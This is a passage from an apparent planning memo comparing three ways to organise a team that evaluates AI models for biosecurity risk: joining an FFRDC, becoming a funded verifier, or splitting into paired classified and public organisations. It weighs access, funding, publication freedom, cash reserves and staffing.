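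| | FFRDC | Verifier | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Classified knowledge of weapons programmes, and models that agencies or developers supply | Models and records that the arbitrator orders companies to provide, but nothing classified | Classified knowledge for four people, and models that companies choose to share for the other eight |
| Money | All from one agency | All from the fund | Two-thirds from a foundation, one-third from government |
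| Publication | After the sponsor's review, and often not at all | A short public statement on each model | Free for the eight, within the companies' terms, and rare for the four |
| Cost of losing the sponsor | All income, and probably the clearances | All income, if the oversight body withdraws its approval | One part of the pair, while the other continues |

If the FFRDC team or the verifier lost its whole budget, the reserve would last three months. The pair looks safer. If it lost only the government contract, the gap would be about $133,000 a month, which the reserve would cover for nine months. If it lost only the foundation's funding, the reserve would last four and a half months.

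But those figures depend on the two organisations sharing one reserve. If the team divides the money in proportion to their budgets, each has three months' cover, the same as in the other designs. Sharing the reserve makes the pair more financially secure but makes their claim to be separate less credible. The team would have to decide which matters more before signing any agreements.

Splitting the organisation in two has other drawbacks. A second director, board and set of accounts might cost $300,000 a year, about 6% of the budget. Staff couldn't move easily between the two organisations. A biologist who had read classified reports would need official review before publishing on the same subject, so she would have to stay mostly on the government side. With only four people on that side, two resignations could stop its work.

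The choice depends mainly on which questions the team wants to answer. Suppose it has ten for next year. Seven need only published biology and access to a model, and three need the government's knowledge of how real weapons programmes failed. If the team joined the FFRDC, it would give up control over publishing seven answers to get the information for three. The pair would suit it better, because four of its twelve staff could work on the three that need classified information and the other eight could publish the rest. If seven of the ten questions needed classified information, the FFRDC would be better, because a public nonprofit would have little left to work on.

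The verifier design would give the team the strongest claim to access companies' models, because a company couldn't turn it away for being critical. But no fund for verifiers exists, so the team can't pay next year's salaries from one. It could split now and apply for verifier status if a state or Congress creates a fund. Until then, the public half should avoid taking money from AI companies or selling them advice, since either could disqualify it later.

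Before accepting the foundation's grant, the team should also ask for a year's written notice of any decision not to renew it. At $3.2 million a year, that notice would be worth far more than its share of the reserve.
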